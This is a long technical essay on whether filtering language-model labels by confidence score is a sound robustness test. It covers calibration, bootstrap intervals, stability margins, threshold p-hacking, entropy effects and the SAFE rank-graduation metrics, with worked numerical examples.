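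In the published counts, each of the three answers was correct for exactly a third of the 498 replies, but Jev chose "not at all" for 422 of them (85%) and another label for only 76. Even if all 76 had passed the 0.9 threshold, "not at all" would still have made up about 80% of the retained labels. The share would therefore have looked fairly steady in a filtering test, despite being more than twice the true figure.

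Calibration varied by task for other models as well as Jev. Claude Opus 5, the best calibrated of the language models overall, had a median calibration error of 0.066 across the tasks but 0.514 on empathy. The researchers also couldn't predict where confidence would fail. They expected Jev's calibration to be worse on Indian English than on comparable tasks, because models often do badly on dialects, but it was second best of the 15 tasks, behind figurative language. They recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each new concept.

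The same threshold also means very different things for different models. In this table, each figure is the median over the 15 tasks.

| Model | Calibration error | Coverage at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 0.862 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 0.942 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 0.815 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 0.738 |
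| Qwen3 235B | 0.307 | 85% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 0.637 |

Filtering at a confidence threshold of 0.9 typically removes about one in seven of GPT-5.6 Luna's labels and nine in ten of Claude Sonnet 5's. The same threshold is therefore a much easier robustness test for a total based on Luna's labels.

A poorly calibrated confidence score can still rank predictions usefully. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was far too high, but it had the largest area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, 0.801 compared with 0.783 for Claude Opus 5, which had low calibration error. The area also depends partly on a model's overall accuracy, so it doesn't measure ranking alone.

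### Bunched scores

Language models, like people, tend to answer in round numbers. In the tests by Ibrahim and Zaki, most of the stated confidence scores were one of a few round values between 0.7 and 0.95. Jev's scores covered the whole range, with a peak near 1.

A model can appear better calibrated than it is when its confidence scores bunch together. The researchers' main measure divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 15 equal intervals. When they instead formed 15 groups with equal numbers of predictions, the median error of Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.075 to 0.156, while Jev's barely changed. Sonnet's apparent advantage over Jev therefore depended on how they grouped the predictions.

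For the filtering test, the bigger problem is that when scores are bunched, many different thresholds keep the same items. Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and gives 3,000 a confidence of 0.95, 4,500 a confidence of 0.90 and the rest something lower. Thresholds of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95 all keep the same 3,000 comments. The three identical points these produce on a chart are only one confirmation of the result, though they might look like three.

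Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, provide an extreme case. They had GPT-4.1 read what about 10,000 baseball fans wrote about a game and predict the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given. The model could mark its confidence as high, medium or low, but it never chose low, so only one threshold was possible. That threshold was informative, since 82% of the high-confidence predictions fell within one point of the fan's rating, compared with 47% of the medium-confidence ones.

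Even so, the label mostly measured how clearly the text was written, and a text can be clear about something other than what the analyst wants to measure. One fan wrote that the experience was a 10 but that "this exact game" was a 2. The model predicted 2 with high confidence, but the fan's rating was 10.

### Cut-offs and coverage levels

An analyst can set thresholds as fixed cut-offs, such as 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, or as fixed coverage levels, such as the most confident 90%, 80% and 70%. Fixed cut-offs make sense when the scores are calibrated, because each one then corresponds to a known minimum accuracy. They also don't force the analyst to discard any predictions when every score is above the cut-off.

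The number of classes limits which cut-offs do anything. With K classes, the top probability is at least 1/K: 0.5 for two classes, 0.33 for three and 0.1 for ten. Any threshold at or below this floor keeps everything. The same cut-off is also stricter for some tasks than for others. A threshold of 0.5 never removes anything from a two-class task, but a ten-class prediction needs five times its minimum to pass. To compare tasks, an analyst can rescale the top probability so that the floor becomes 0 and certainty stays at 1:

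rescaled score = (top probability − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

On this scale, a top probability of 0.8 becomes 0.60 with two classes and 0.78 with ten. The margin needs no such correction because its minimum is always 0. Stated confidence has no minimum tied to the number of classes, since a language model can output one of two labels with a stated confidence of 0.2.

Models do not all compute "confidence" the same way. It usually means the top probability, but one of the open decision models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested returns the gap between its two highest probabilities. A two-class prediction with a top probability of 0.8 then has a "confidence" of 0.6, so it fails a threshold of 0.7 that it would pass under the usual definition.

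Coverage levels avoid these problems. Removing the least confident 20% of predictions is equally severe for every model, and strictly increasing recalibration doesn't change which predictions are removed. But a coverage level doesn't measure the quality of the predictions, so the least confident 20% might be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

Coverage levels are usually the better choice for a filtering test, because the test measures how much the total depends on the least certain data. An analyst can still report the score at each cut. A grid of 100%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% shows both the effect of removing a few very doubtful cases and any steady drift as more are removed. Evenly spaced score thresholds are often less useful. If most scores are above 0.9, a grid that stops at 0.8 hardly tests anything.

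Tied scores can make an exact coverage level impossible to reach with a threshold alone. In the example with 10,000 comments, keeping half means randomly choosing 2,000 of the 4,500 comments that scored 0.90. Rabanser and Papernot suggest adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores, which breaks ties without affecting the rest of the order. An analyst should repeat this several times to see whether the total depends on which tied comments are kept.

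If a cut-off keeps a fraction c of a pilot sample of m items, its coverage in the full collection will typically differ from c by about √(c(1 − c)/m). At 80% coverage, that is 4 percentage points for a pilot of 100 and 1.3 for a pilot of 1,000. Computing the cut-off on the full collection avoids this error and needs no labels.

### The paired bootstrap

Comparing the separate confidence intervals for totals at different thresholds gives the wrong uncertainty for the differences between those totals, because the samples are nested. Every prediction kept at a threshold of 0.8 is also kept at 0.7, so chance variation in the sample moves both totals together.

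For a class share, simple algebra shows what filtering depends on. Let c be the coverage, p(kept) the share among the retained predictions and p(dropped) the share among the discarded ones. The full share is a weighted average of the two, which gives

p(kept) − p(full) = (1 − c) × (p(kept) − p(dropped))

Suppose 60% of 10,000 comments are negative, and filtering to 80% coverage raises the share to 62%. The discarded comments must then be 52% negative, and the 2-point change equals 0.2 × (62 − 52). The standard error of this change is about 0.25 points, which gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.5 points. Treating the two shares as coming from separate samples would give a standard error of 0.73 points and an interval of 0.6 to 3.4, almost three times as wide.

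For most other aggregate outputs no such formula is handy, but the paired bootstrap works for nearly all of them:

1. Draw N items at random with replacement from the full, unfiltered set of N, and keep each item's label and confidence score attached. If the items come in groups, such as many comments by one person, draw whole groups.
2. Apply every threshold to this one resample, and compute the total at each. With coverage levels, find the cut-offs again within the resample.
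3. Subtract the resample's own unfiltered total from each filtered total, and save the differences.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times.
5. For each threshold, take the range that holds the middle 95% of the saved differences.

The essential part is that all the thresholds share a resample.

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, measured how much paired resampling matters in a related problem. They combined measures of a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness, all computed on the same test items, into one score. In simulations where they knew the true score, 95% intervals from the paired bootstrap contained it 94.1% to 97.1% of the time. When they resampled separately for each measure, the intervals contained it 80.2% to 99.8% of the time.

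Sokolov and colleagues averaged their measures, and ignoring a positive correlation between measures makes the interval for an average too narrow. The filtering test takes a difference, so the same mistake makes the interval too wide, and the analyst can mistake a real change for noise.

Breaking ties at random adds a second source of random variation. The interval includes this variation only if the analyst breaks the ties again in every resample instead of reusing one fixed draw.

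### How much change still counts as stable

The analyst needs both an interval for the change and a stability margin to judge whether the conclusion is robust. The margin is the largest change that would leave the conclusion intact, and the analyst has to choose it before seeing the filtered totals.

The margin should depend on how the result will be used. If a report claims that most comments are negative, and the share before filtering is 60%, the claim still holds after any fall of less than 10 points. If it claims that negativity rose from 55% last year, a fall of 5 points would erase the rise, so a margin of 2 points would be more sensible. For a ranking, the condition might be that the same three topics stay at the top. For a regression coefficient, the margin might be a fixed fraction of the effect. The standard error is a poor margin because it is largest in small samples, which would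 make the test easiest to pass there.

With a margin of 3 points, the total counts as stable if the whole interval for the change lies between −3 and +3. This is an equivalence test, which typically uses a 90% interval, so a 95% interval is slightly stricter. To claim stability over the whole grid, the analyst should require the total to pass at every threshold. This requirement doesn't raise the risk of a false claim of stability, so it needs no correction for multiple tests.

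The usual significance test instead checks whether the data rule out a change of exactly zero. The two tests can give opposite impressions. This table uses the earlier example, in which filtering raises the negative share from 60% to 62%, with two sample sizes.

| Number of comments | Change | 95% interval | Significant? | Stable within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +2.0 points | 1.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
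| 400 | +2.0 points | −0.5 to 4.5 | No | Not established |

With 400 comments the change is not significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of 4.5 points, so they don't show that filtering made no difference. With 10,000 comments the change is clearly real and clearly too small to matter. An analyst who treats "not significant" as "stable" is more likely to call a result stable when the sample is small, and filtering makes samples smaller.

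The same reasoning applies to the study of Google's AI summaries. Filtering changed its estimate of the extra effect on experience-based communities, 9.87 comments a day, by 0.3, and raised the standard error from 2.55 to 3.05. When one sample contains the other and the noise is similar throughout, the variance of the change is roughly the difference between the two variances. Here the difference is 3.05² − 2.55² = 2.8, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 and a 95% interval for the change of −3.6 to +3.0 comments. The observed change was tiny, but the study would not have established stability with a margin of 20% of the effect, or about 2 comments, because the interval extends beyond it.

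### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

An analyst who tries several scores and thresholds but reports only one can mislead readers even if every reported number is correct. Suppose there is no real difference between two groups of comments, and confidence is unrelated to the outcome. One test at the 5% level finds a false difference 5% of the time. If the analyst tests the full set and then the most confident 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and reports whichever result is significant, the chance of a false difference rises to about 14%. It would be 23% with five separate samples, but is lower here because the nested samples overlap. An analyst can also make a result look stable by reporting only the threshold where the total happens to return to its baseline.

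Researchers have far more freedom in choosing the model and prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching wrong scientific conclusions because of how a language model was set up to label data, whether by accident or through manipulation. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

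A researcher who picked the right model and prompt could produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, the researcher could hide it in 98.1% of cases and produce a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Researchers who pick a reasonable setup without looking at the results would still, on average, reach the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smallest.

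Those error rates count any disagreement with the human labels about statistical significance, so a shift from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as an error. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold, where they approached 70%. But the reversed signs can't be borderline cases, because both results had to be significant.

Baumann and colleagues distinguish LLM hacking, which happens while researchers generate the data, from p-hacking, in which researchers adjust the analysis until a result becomes significant, for example by removing outliers. Choosing a confidence threshold after seeing the results is a form of p-hacking, and its risk adds to that of LLM hacking. Their study did not vary confidence thresholds, but trying six would turn its 90 to 126 combinations of model and prompt for each task into 540 to 756. A filter is also easy to defend afterwards, because discarding doubtful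 labels looks like ordinary care.

They recommend registering model and prompt choices before the analysis and reporting every combination tried, which suits thresholds as well. For a filtering test, that means registering the score, the grid and the stability margin, then publishing the total and the coverage at every threshold. Ibrahim and Zaki did something similar, registering six thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 before the main tests. They also predicted in advance that on the median task, Jev's labels at 0.9 or above would be at least 85% accurate and cover at least 15% of the items. Coverage exceeded the target, but accuracy was 81.5%, so they reported that the prediction had failed. If they had chosen an accuracy target of 80% after seeing the results, they could have reported the same data as a success.

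## What filtering changes whether or not the labels are right

Registering the thresholds in advance stops an analyst from picking a convenient result, but filtering itself still changes some results. Keeping only high-confidence predictions tends to make topics look clearer. It can also shift a class's share or leave it the same, for reasons unrelated to whether the labels are right.

### The cap on entropy

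When a prediction passes the threshold θ, one class has a probability of at least θ, and the other classes share at most 1 − θ. This limits the prediction's entropy, which is highest when the top class has exactly θ and the others split the rest equally. With K classes, and θ of at least 1/K, the highest possible entropy is

cap = −θ × ln θ − (1 − θ) × ln(1 − θ) + (1 − θ) × ln(K − 1)

Sason and Verdú (2017) prove this limit in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* and also give the lowest possible entropy for a given top probability. This table applies both limits to three classes. Entropy is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and an unfiltered prediction can have up to 1.10 nats.

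| Threshold θ | Kept predictions have at most | Discarded predictions have more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

With three classes, a threshold of 0.4 barely limits entropy, but a threshold of 0.8 rules out the top 40% of its range. With two classes, entropy depends only on the top probability and falls as it rises, so the average entropy of individual predictions must fall whenever the filter removes some and keeps others. With three classes, the average can rise, because some discarded predictions have lower entropy than some kept ones. At θ = 0.8, the filter keeps a prediction of (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), which has an entropy of 0.64, and discards one of (0.79, 0.21, 0), which has an entropy of 0.51. Such cases are unusual, and the average nearly always falls.

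These effects of filtering don't depend on whether the labels are correct. Suppose a programming error swaps the positive and negative probabilities in every prediction, so that (0.91, 0.06, 0.03) becomes (0.06, 0.91, 0.03). If the classifier used to get every positive and negative comment right, it now gets all of them wrong. Each prediction still has the same confidence and entropy, and each topic still has the same dominance, so a chart of entropy or dominance against the threshold would look identical for the two versions.

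Low entropy in a classifier's softmax outputs does not guarantee a low error rate. The formula for the cap is a version of Fano's inequality, which links low entropy to a low error rate, but the inequality applies to true probabilities, and filtering does not bring the softmax outputs closer to those.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The cap applies to single predictions, but the entropy of a topic's mean profile combines their uncertainty with their disagreement. The two contributions add up exactly:

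entropy of the mean profile = average entropy of the predictions + their disagreement

The disagreement term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance of the predictions from their mean profile. The distance of prediction i from the profile w is its Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(pᵢ, w) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) × ln(pᵢ(s) / w(s))

The equation above comes from splitting the logarithm into ln pᵢ(s) − ln w(s) and averaging over all the predictions. The ln pᵢ(s) term becomes minus the average entropy. In the second term, ln w(s) is the same for every prediction, so averaging turns pᵢ(s) into w(s) and leaves −Σₛ w(s) × ln w(s), which is the entropy of the mean profile. The average distance is therefore the entropy of the mean profile minus the average entropy. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) gives the same derivation for predictions with unequal weights.

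*Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) also interprets this quantity as mutual information. For a topic, it measures how much you learn about the sentiment from knowing which mention you are looking at. If all the predictions are identical, you learn nothing and the disagreement is zero.

Filtering caps the average entropy but not the disagreement. The three mentions in the battery example were positive, negative and neutral, with confidence scores of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.60. In this table and the next, some sums are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

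| Threshold θ | Mentions kept | Average entropy | Disagreement | Entropy of mean profile | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.495 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the topic's entropy falls by 0.24. About three quarters of that fall comes from the lower average entropy, and the disagreement hardly changes. At 0.9, only the positive mention is left, and a divided topic looks clearly positive only because that mention's confidence score was 0.91 and the other's was 0.87.

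Filtering can also make a topic look more divided. Suppose a topic has eight mentions with (positive, negative, neutral) probabilities of (0.78, 0.11, 0.11), one with (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and one with (0.05, 0.90, 0.05).

| Threshold θ | Mentions kept | Average entropy | Disagreement | Entropy of mean profile | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

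The eight moderately confident positive mentions just miss the threshold, which leaves one strongly positive and one strongly negative mention. The average entropy falls, but the disagreement triples, so the entropy of the mean profile rises. The changes Stracqualursi and Agati predicted are reasonable to expect on average over many topics, but a single topic can change in the opposite direction.

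As θ approaches 1, each remaining prediction puts nearly all its probability on one class. The mean profile then approaches the share of remaining predictions assigned to each class, and almost all of its entropy comes from disagreement between predictions. At lower thresholds, an analyst can use the cap on a single prediction's entropy to calculate the minimum that must come from disagreement. If a three-class topic has an entropy of 1.00 at θ = 0.8, single predictions can account for at most 0.64, so at least 0.36 comes from disagreement.

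Dominance gives a similar bound on how the labels divide. Let D be the dominance after filtering and q the fraction of retained predictions labeled with the topic's leading class. Those predictions each give the leading class a probability between θ and 1, and the others each give it at most 1 − θ. So q must lie between (D − (1 − θ))/θ and D/θ. For "trump" in the Reddit comments, where dominance is 0.53 at θ = 0.8, between 41% and 66% of the retained mentions have the leading class as their label.

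Filtering also affects comparisons between sources. Stracqualursi and Agati use the same divergence to measure how differently posts and comments treat a topic. Suppose every post on a topic is labelled positive and every comment negative. In each source, half the predictions give their label a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, with the remainder split equally between the other two labels. The divergence is 0.19 nats before filtering. At θ = 0.8, only the 0.9 predictions remain and the divergence rises to 0.46 nats, although no label has changed.

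### Random deletion also lowers entropy

Filtering leaves fewer predictions, which tends to lower the entropy no matter how the analyst chooses which to keep. Deleting one of the three mentions in the battery example at random, instead of by confidence, shows this effect.

| Mention deleted | Entropy of mean profile | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| Neutral (lowest confidence) | 0.83 | 0.495 |
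| Negative | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Positive (highest confidence) | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Average of the three deletions | 0.92 | 0.53 |

Any deletion lowers the entropy and raises the dominance. Random deletion lowers the entropy by an average of 0.15, well over half the fall of 0.24 from filtering. On average, it also raises the dominance more than filtering does.

A small subset is usually more lopsided than the full set. Across all subsets of a given size, these imbalances cancel out, so the average profile equals that of the full set. But subsets that lean positive and subsets that lean negative both have low entropy, so the average entropy is lower than that of the full set.

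*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that entropy estimated from counted labels is too low by roughly (r − 1)/(2n) on average, where r is the number of classes and n is the number of random draws. With three classes, that is about 0.10 nats for a topic with 10 mentions and 0.01 for one with 100. The error is usually smaller for averaged probabilities, which vary less than all-or-nothing labels. Still, most topics in a large text collection have only a few mentions, and an average over topics weights them the same as common ones.

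An analyst can measure this effect with a control. For each topic, the analyst deletes as many predictions at random as the threshold removed, recomputes the entropy, and repeats this a few hundred times. Only the difference between the entropy after filtering and the average entropy after random deletion is due to confidence. Ecologists use a similar method, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

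Random deletion also works as a control for the number of topics that survive. If a filter keeps a random 80% of predictions, a topic with one mention has an 80% chance of surviving, and a topic with three has a chance of about 99%. An analyst should therefore expect a small loss of topics even from a filter that ignores confidence.

### How a class share moves

Suppose a classifier makes N predictions, and a share p of them have the label "complaint". The filter keeps a fraction r₁ of the complaints and a fraction r₀ of everything else. That leaves N × p × r₁ complaints and N × (1 − p) × r₀ other predictions, so

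filtered share = p × r₁ / (p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀)

The denominator is the coverage. Unless p is 0 or 1, the filtered share equals p if and only if r₁ = r₀. The true labels don't appear in the formula, because the two retention rates depend only on each prediction's label and confidence.

Filtering multiplies the odds, the ratio of negative comments to all others, by r₁/r₀, where r₁ is the fraction of negative comments kept and r₀ is the fraction of others kept. In the earlier example of ten comments, a threshold of 0.8 kept four of the six negative comments and one of the four others. This makes r₁/r₀ about 2.67, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 4 and the negative share from 60% to 80%.

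Filtering affects the relative ranking of classes only through the retention rates of those classes. Suppose 300 comments are about transport and 250 are about housing, so transport ranks first. If the filter keeps 70% of the transport comments and 90% of the housing comments, 210 transport comments and 225 housing comments remain, and housing ranks first.

A formula that Meng published in 2018 extends this to any average. Survey statisticians use it to calculate how far the average of a sample is from the average of the whole population, and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) gives it in this form:

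shift in the average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction kept, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the full set, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being kept. In surveys, ρ is generally unknown because nobody has answers from people outside the sample. In a filtering test, the analyst can calculate ρ because every discarded item has a predicted label.

The middle factor grows quickly as coverage falls, from 0.33 at 90% coverage to 0.5 at 80%, 1 at 50% and 2 at 20%. With the same correlation, a total moves three times as far at 50% coverage as at 90%, so a stable total is much more informative at low coverage. The formula does not include the size of the collection, so a filter that shifts the total for ten thousand comments would shift it just as far for ten million if the correlation and coverage were the same.

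### Correct labels that fail the test

The two retention rates usually differ, because some classes are harder to recognise than others. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 comments, 200 of them neutral, without a single error. Neutral comments are often short and vague, so the filter might keep 50% of them and 90% of the rest. That would leave 100 neutral comments out of 820, and the neutral share would fall from 20% to 12.2%. The test would make the original share look fragile even though it was exactly right.

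A classifier with realistic errors and perfect calibration can produce the same result. Suppose there are two classes, and all the confidence scores are either 0.95 or 0.75:

| Label | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.75 | Total | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 200 | 170 |
| Not neutral | 720 | 80 | 800 | 744 |

Of the 800 comments labelled "not neutral", 56 are actually neutral, so the true number of neutral comments is 170 + 56 = 226, or 22.6%. The unfiltered estimate of 20% is fairly close. Filtering at 0.8 again gives 12.2%, which is much further from the truth, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and filtering removes the less accurate predictions.

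A strict threshold can remove many correct labels. N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, trained a network to identify diatoms, a type of single-celled algae. It was right on 95% of the test images. At a threshold of 0.934, it deferred 33.8% of them to an expert. Even if all its mistakes were among the deferred images, about 85% of the deferred labels would still have been correct.

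The third of the images that the network deferred included every test image of some rare species, including *Aulacoseira ambigua*, so it was not a random sample. N'gadi and colleagues considered this a success, because an expert would look at those images. A filtering test drops them without anyone looking at them, so such species would nearly disappear from the filtered totals.

Other classifiers have shown the same kind of selection during pseudo-labelling, in which a model learns from its own most confident labels. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a threshold of 0.95 accepted visually distinctive skies more readily than ambiguous scenes with mixed clouds. The researchers concluded that this selection was a problem in addition to any wrong labels. An analyst who used the accepted images to estimate how common each cloud type is would probably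 find too few mixed skies, even if every accepted label was right.

In *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026), a model classifies tweets by members of the US Congress. After one round of pseudo-labelling, its mean confidence was 0.94 for tweets that focused on a problem, a large class, and 0.87 for a smaller class. A single threshold of 0.9 would therefore probably keep a larger proportion of the problem-focused tweets and raise their share of the filtered data.

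Retention rates can also differ between places or periods. Navine, Denton and colleagues (2024) study this in *All Thresholds Barred* using bird recordings, where researchers often count the clips that score above a threshold. A territorial species may use easily recognised calls near its nest and different ones elsewhere. Suppose two sites each have 200 clips with a call, and 80% pass the threshold at the site near nests but only 50% at the other. The counts are 160 and 100, although the birds called equally often. Filtering comments from two websites could create a similar difference.

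### Wrong labels that pass the test

A total can be badly wrong and still hold steady at every threshold. Suppose a classifier labels 200 of 1,000 comments as complaints, but 100 of those are jokes that it misreads with high confidence. It labels the other 800 comments correctly, so the true share of complaints is 10% and the reported share is 20%.

If the filter keeps the same fraction of complaint labels as of other labels, the reported share is 20% at every threshold. This would be so even in the worst case, where the jokes have the highest confidence scores of all the complaint labels:

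| Coverage | Comments kept | Labelled as complaints | Reported share | Real complaints among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100 |
| 80% | 800 | 160 | 20% | 60 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0 |

At 50% coverage, every remaining complaint label is wrong, yet the reported share has not changed. To correct the 20% figure, people would have to check a sample of the labels.

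A program that never reads the comments can also pass. Let it label 70% of them negative, 20% neutral and 10% positive, entirely at random. It then draws a confidence score at random between 0.4 and 1 and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two classes. Apart from chance variation, a large collection of comments would give these results:

| | All predictions | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
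| Coverage | 100% | 33% |
| Labelled negative | 70% | 70% |
| Entropy of mean profile | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Dominance | 0.535 | 0.645 |

The class shares stay the same because the confidence scores are unrelated to the labels, so every class has the same retention rate. Entropy falls and dominance rises, as Stracqualursi and Agati predicted for a real model. If the comments are evenly divided among the three sentiments, a third of the labels are right both before and after filtering. This program does better on the test than the perfectly accurate classifier whose neutral share fell to 12.2%.

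A stable share is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. It means that the filter removed items in the class at about the same rate as all other items.

Setting a separate threshold for each class can accidentally guarantee that the class shares stay stable. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* suggests a higher threshold for the large class than for the small one, for example 0.85 and 0.75, or a quota for each class. That makes sense when the aim is a balanced set of training examples. In a filtering test, however, the shares cannot change if the thresholds keep the same fraction of every class.

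### What a change can reveal

Instability is usually more informative than stability, because it identifies the labels that deserve a closer look. If filtering changes a label's share, it must have kept that label at a different rate from the others. The ratio of the two rates equals the label's odds after filtering divided by its odds before, which can be calculated from the published shares alone. In the study of education grants, filtering lowered the share of "balanced" proposals from 28.1% to 22.8%. The odds fell from 0.391 to 0.295, so the filter kept balanced labels at about 76% of the rate for the others.

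An analyst cannot tell from the size of the change whether the filtered or the unfiltered figure is more accurate. In the example with 200 neutral comments, the share fell from 20% to 12.2%, although the unfiltered figure was right. In the example with 100 complaints and 100 misread jokes, the share would fall by a similar amount if the classifier had low confidence in all the jokes and high confidence in everything else. Filtering would then remove exactly the 100 mistakes and leave 100 complaints among 900 comments, so the share would fall from 20% to 11.1%, close to the true 10%.

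The analyst can distinguish these cases by checking some of the discarded labels. If most of the discarded neutral labels are correct, the class is harder to recognise, and the analyst should keep the unfiltered total. If most are wrong, the unfiltered total probably includes too many neutral comments, though the analyst would still have to check for neutral comments that were given other labels. Checking fifty discarded labels from the class that changed most is often enough to tell which explanation is closer, and it takes far less work than labelling the whole collection.

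For each topic, the analyst should look at the average entropy and the disagreement separately. Filtering almost always lowers the average entropy, so a fall can be ignored. A rise in disagreement, as in the example with ten mentions, means that the most confident predictions conflict more than the full set did. In that example, the unfiltered profile looked like mild approval even though it included two strong, opposite predictions. Someone should read those two comments, because they may show a real dispute, or one may be sarcasm that the classifier labeled by its literal meaning.

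## Whether the test shows a trade-off between explainability and robustness

In the Reddit study, entropy falls and dominance rises as the confidence threshold goes up. Stracqualursi and Agati call this an "explainability–robustness trade-off", which literally means that a model becomes easier to explain but less robust as the analyst discards more uncertain cases. The filtering curve doesn't show that. The outputs look more decisive because the analyst is counting fewer of them, and nobody measured how the model responds to altered text. The phrase makes more sense in the context of SAFE, the framework that inspired the test.

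### The SAFE metrics

Paolo Giudici of the University of Pavia and several co-authors developed SAFE, a set of measures for judging AI models. The letters stand for sustainable (secure, in some papers), accurate, fair and explainable. Its three main metrics share one formula, which measures how well one list of numbers reproduces the order of another. Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues call the general form RGX and obtain each metric by changing the two lists (*On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*, 2025).

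| Metric | First list (Y) | Second list (Z) | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA) | True values | Predictions | Yes |
| Rank Graduation Explainability (RGE) | Predictions using every feature | Predictions with one or more features removed | No |
| Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR) | Predictions on the original inputs | Predictions on perturbed inputs | No |

To compute RGX, sort Y from smallest to largest and keep a running total. Then make a second running total with Y sorted from largest to smallest, and a third with Y arranged in the order of Z. Plotted as curves, the third always lies on or between the other two:

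RGX(Y, Z) = 1 − (area between the Z-order and smallest-first curves) ÷ (area between the largest-first and smallest-first curves)

The result is 1 if Z puts the items in the same order as Y, and 0 if Z reverses that order. When Y contains only zeros and ones, RGX equals the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each of four comments is negative. An analyst reruns it after adding typos to the comments, and again after deleting their adjectives.

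| Comment | Truly negative? | Original | With typing errors | Without adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | No | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | Yes | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For RGR, the original probabilities in rising order have running totals of 0.1, 0.5, 1.1 and 2.0. In falling order, the totals are 0.9, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.0. The typing errors swap B and C, so the totals in the new order are 0.1, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0. The differences from the rising-order totals add up to 0.2 for the new order and 2.6 for the falling order, so RGR is 1 − 0.2/2.6 = 0.92. The same steps give an RGE of 0.69 for adjectives. RGA is 0.75, because the classifier correctly orders three of the four pairs of a negative and a non-negative comment.

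These metrics use only the order of the second list, so they can miss changes in probability that alter labels. If the typing errors had halved every probability, RGR would still be 1, even though the probabilities for A and B would have dropped below 0.5 and both would have lost their negative labels.

RGE is easy to misread because, as Auricchio and colleagues define it, a high value means that removing the feature hardly changed the order of the predictions. The adjectives in the example have a fairly low RGE, which suggests that the classifier relies on them.

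### Filtering by the SAFE definitions

The same four comments show how filtering differs from a robustness test. Their confidence scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps A and D. Filtering doesn't change the probabilities of these two comments, so comparing them before and after gives an RGR of exactly 1. The same is true for any model at any threshold that leaves something to compare. RGA, however, rises from 0.75 to 1 because the filter removes the two comments that the classifier put in the wrong order.

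Giudici's own group treats the removal of cases as a test of accuracy. Chen, Giudici and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers*, trained five models to recognise brain tumours in MRI scans. They removed more and more scans, ranked by the model's confidence, and recorded the results as an RGA curve. To test robustness, they added noise to the scans or rotated and shifted them, and to test explainability, they blurred the most relevant parts of each image.

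Stracqualursi and Agati state that their test, unlike RGR, involves no input perturbation, though they describe its purpose as parallel to that of RGR. They also present their approach as a way to apply SAFE's principles where labels are missing and accuracy can't be measured. But only RGA needs labels, so they could have added typing errors to the Reddit comments, run the model again and computed RGR for each sentiment. Because the model also picks out the topics, they would have had to match the mentions between the two runs, which is a modest amount of work.

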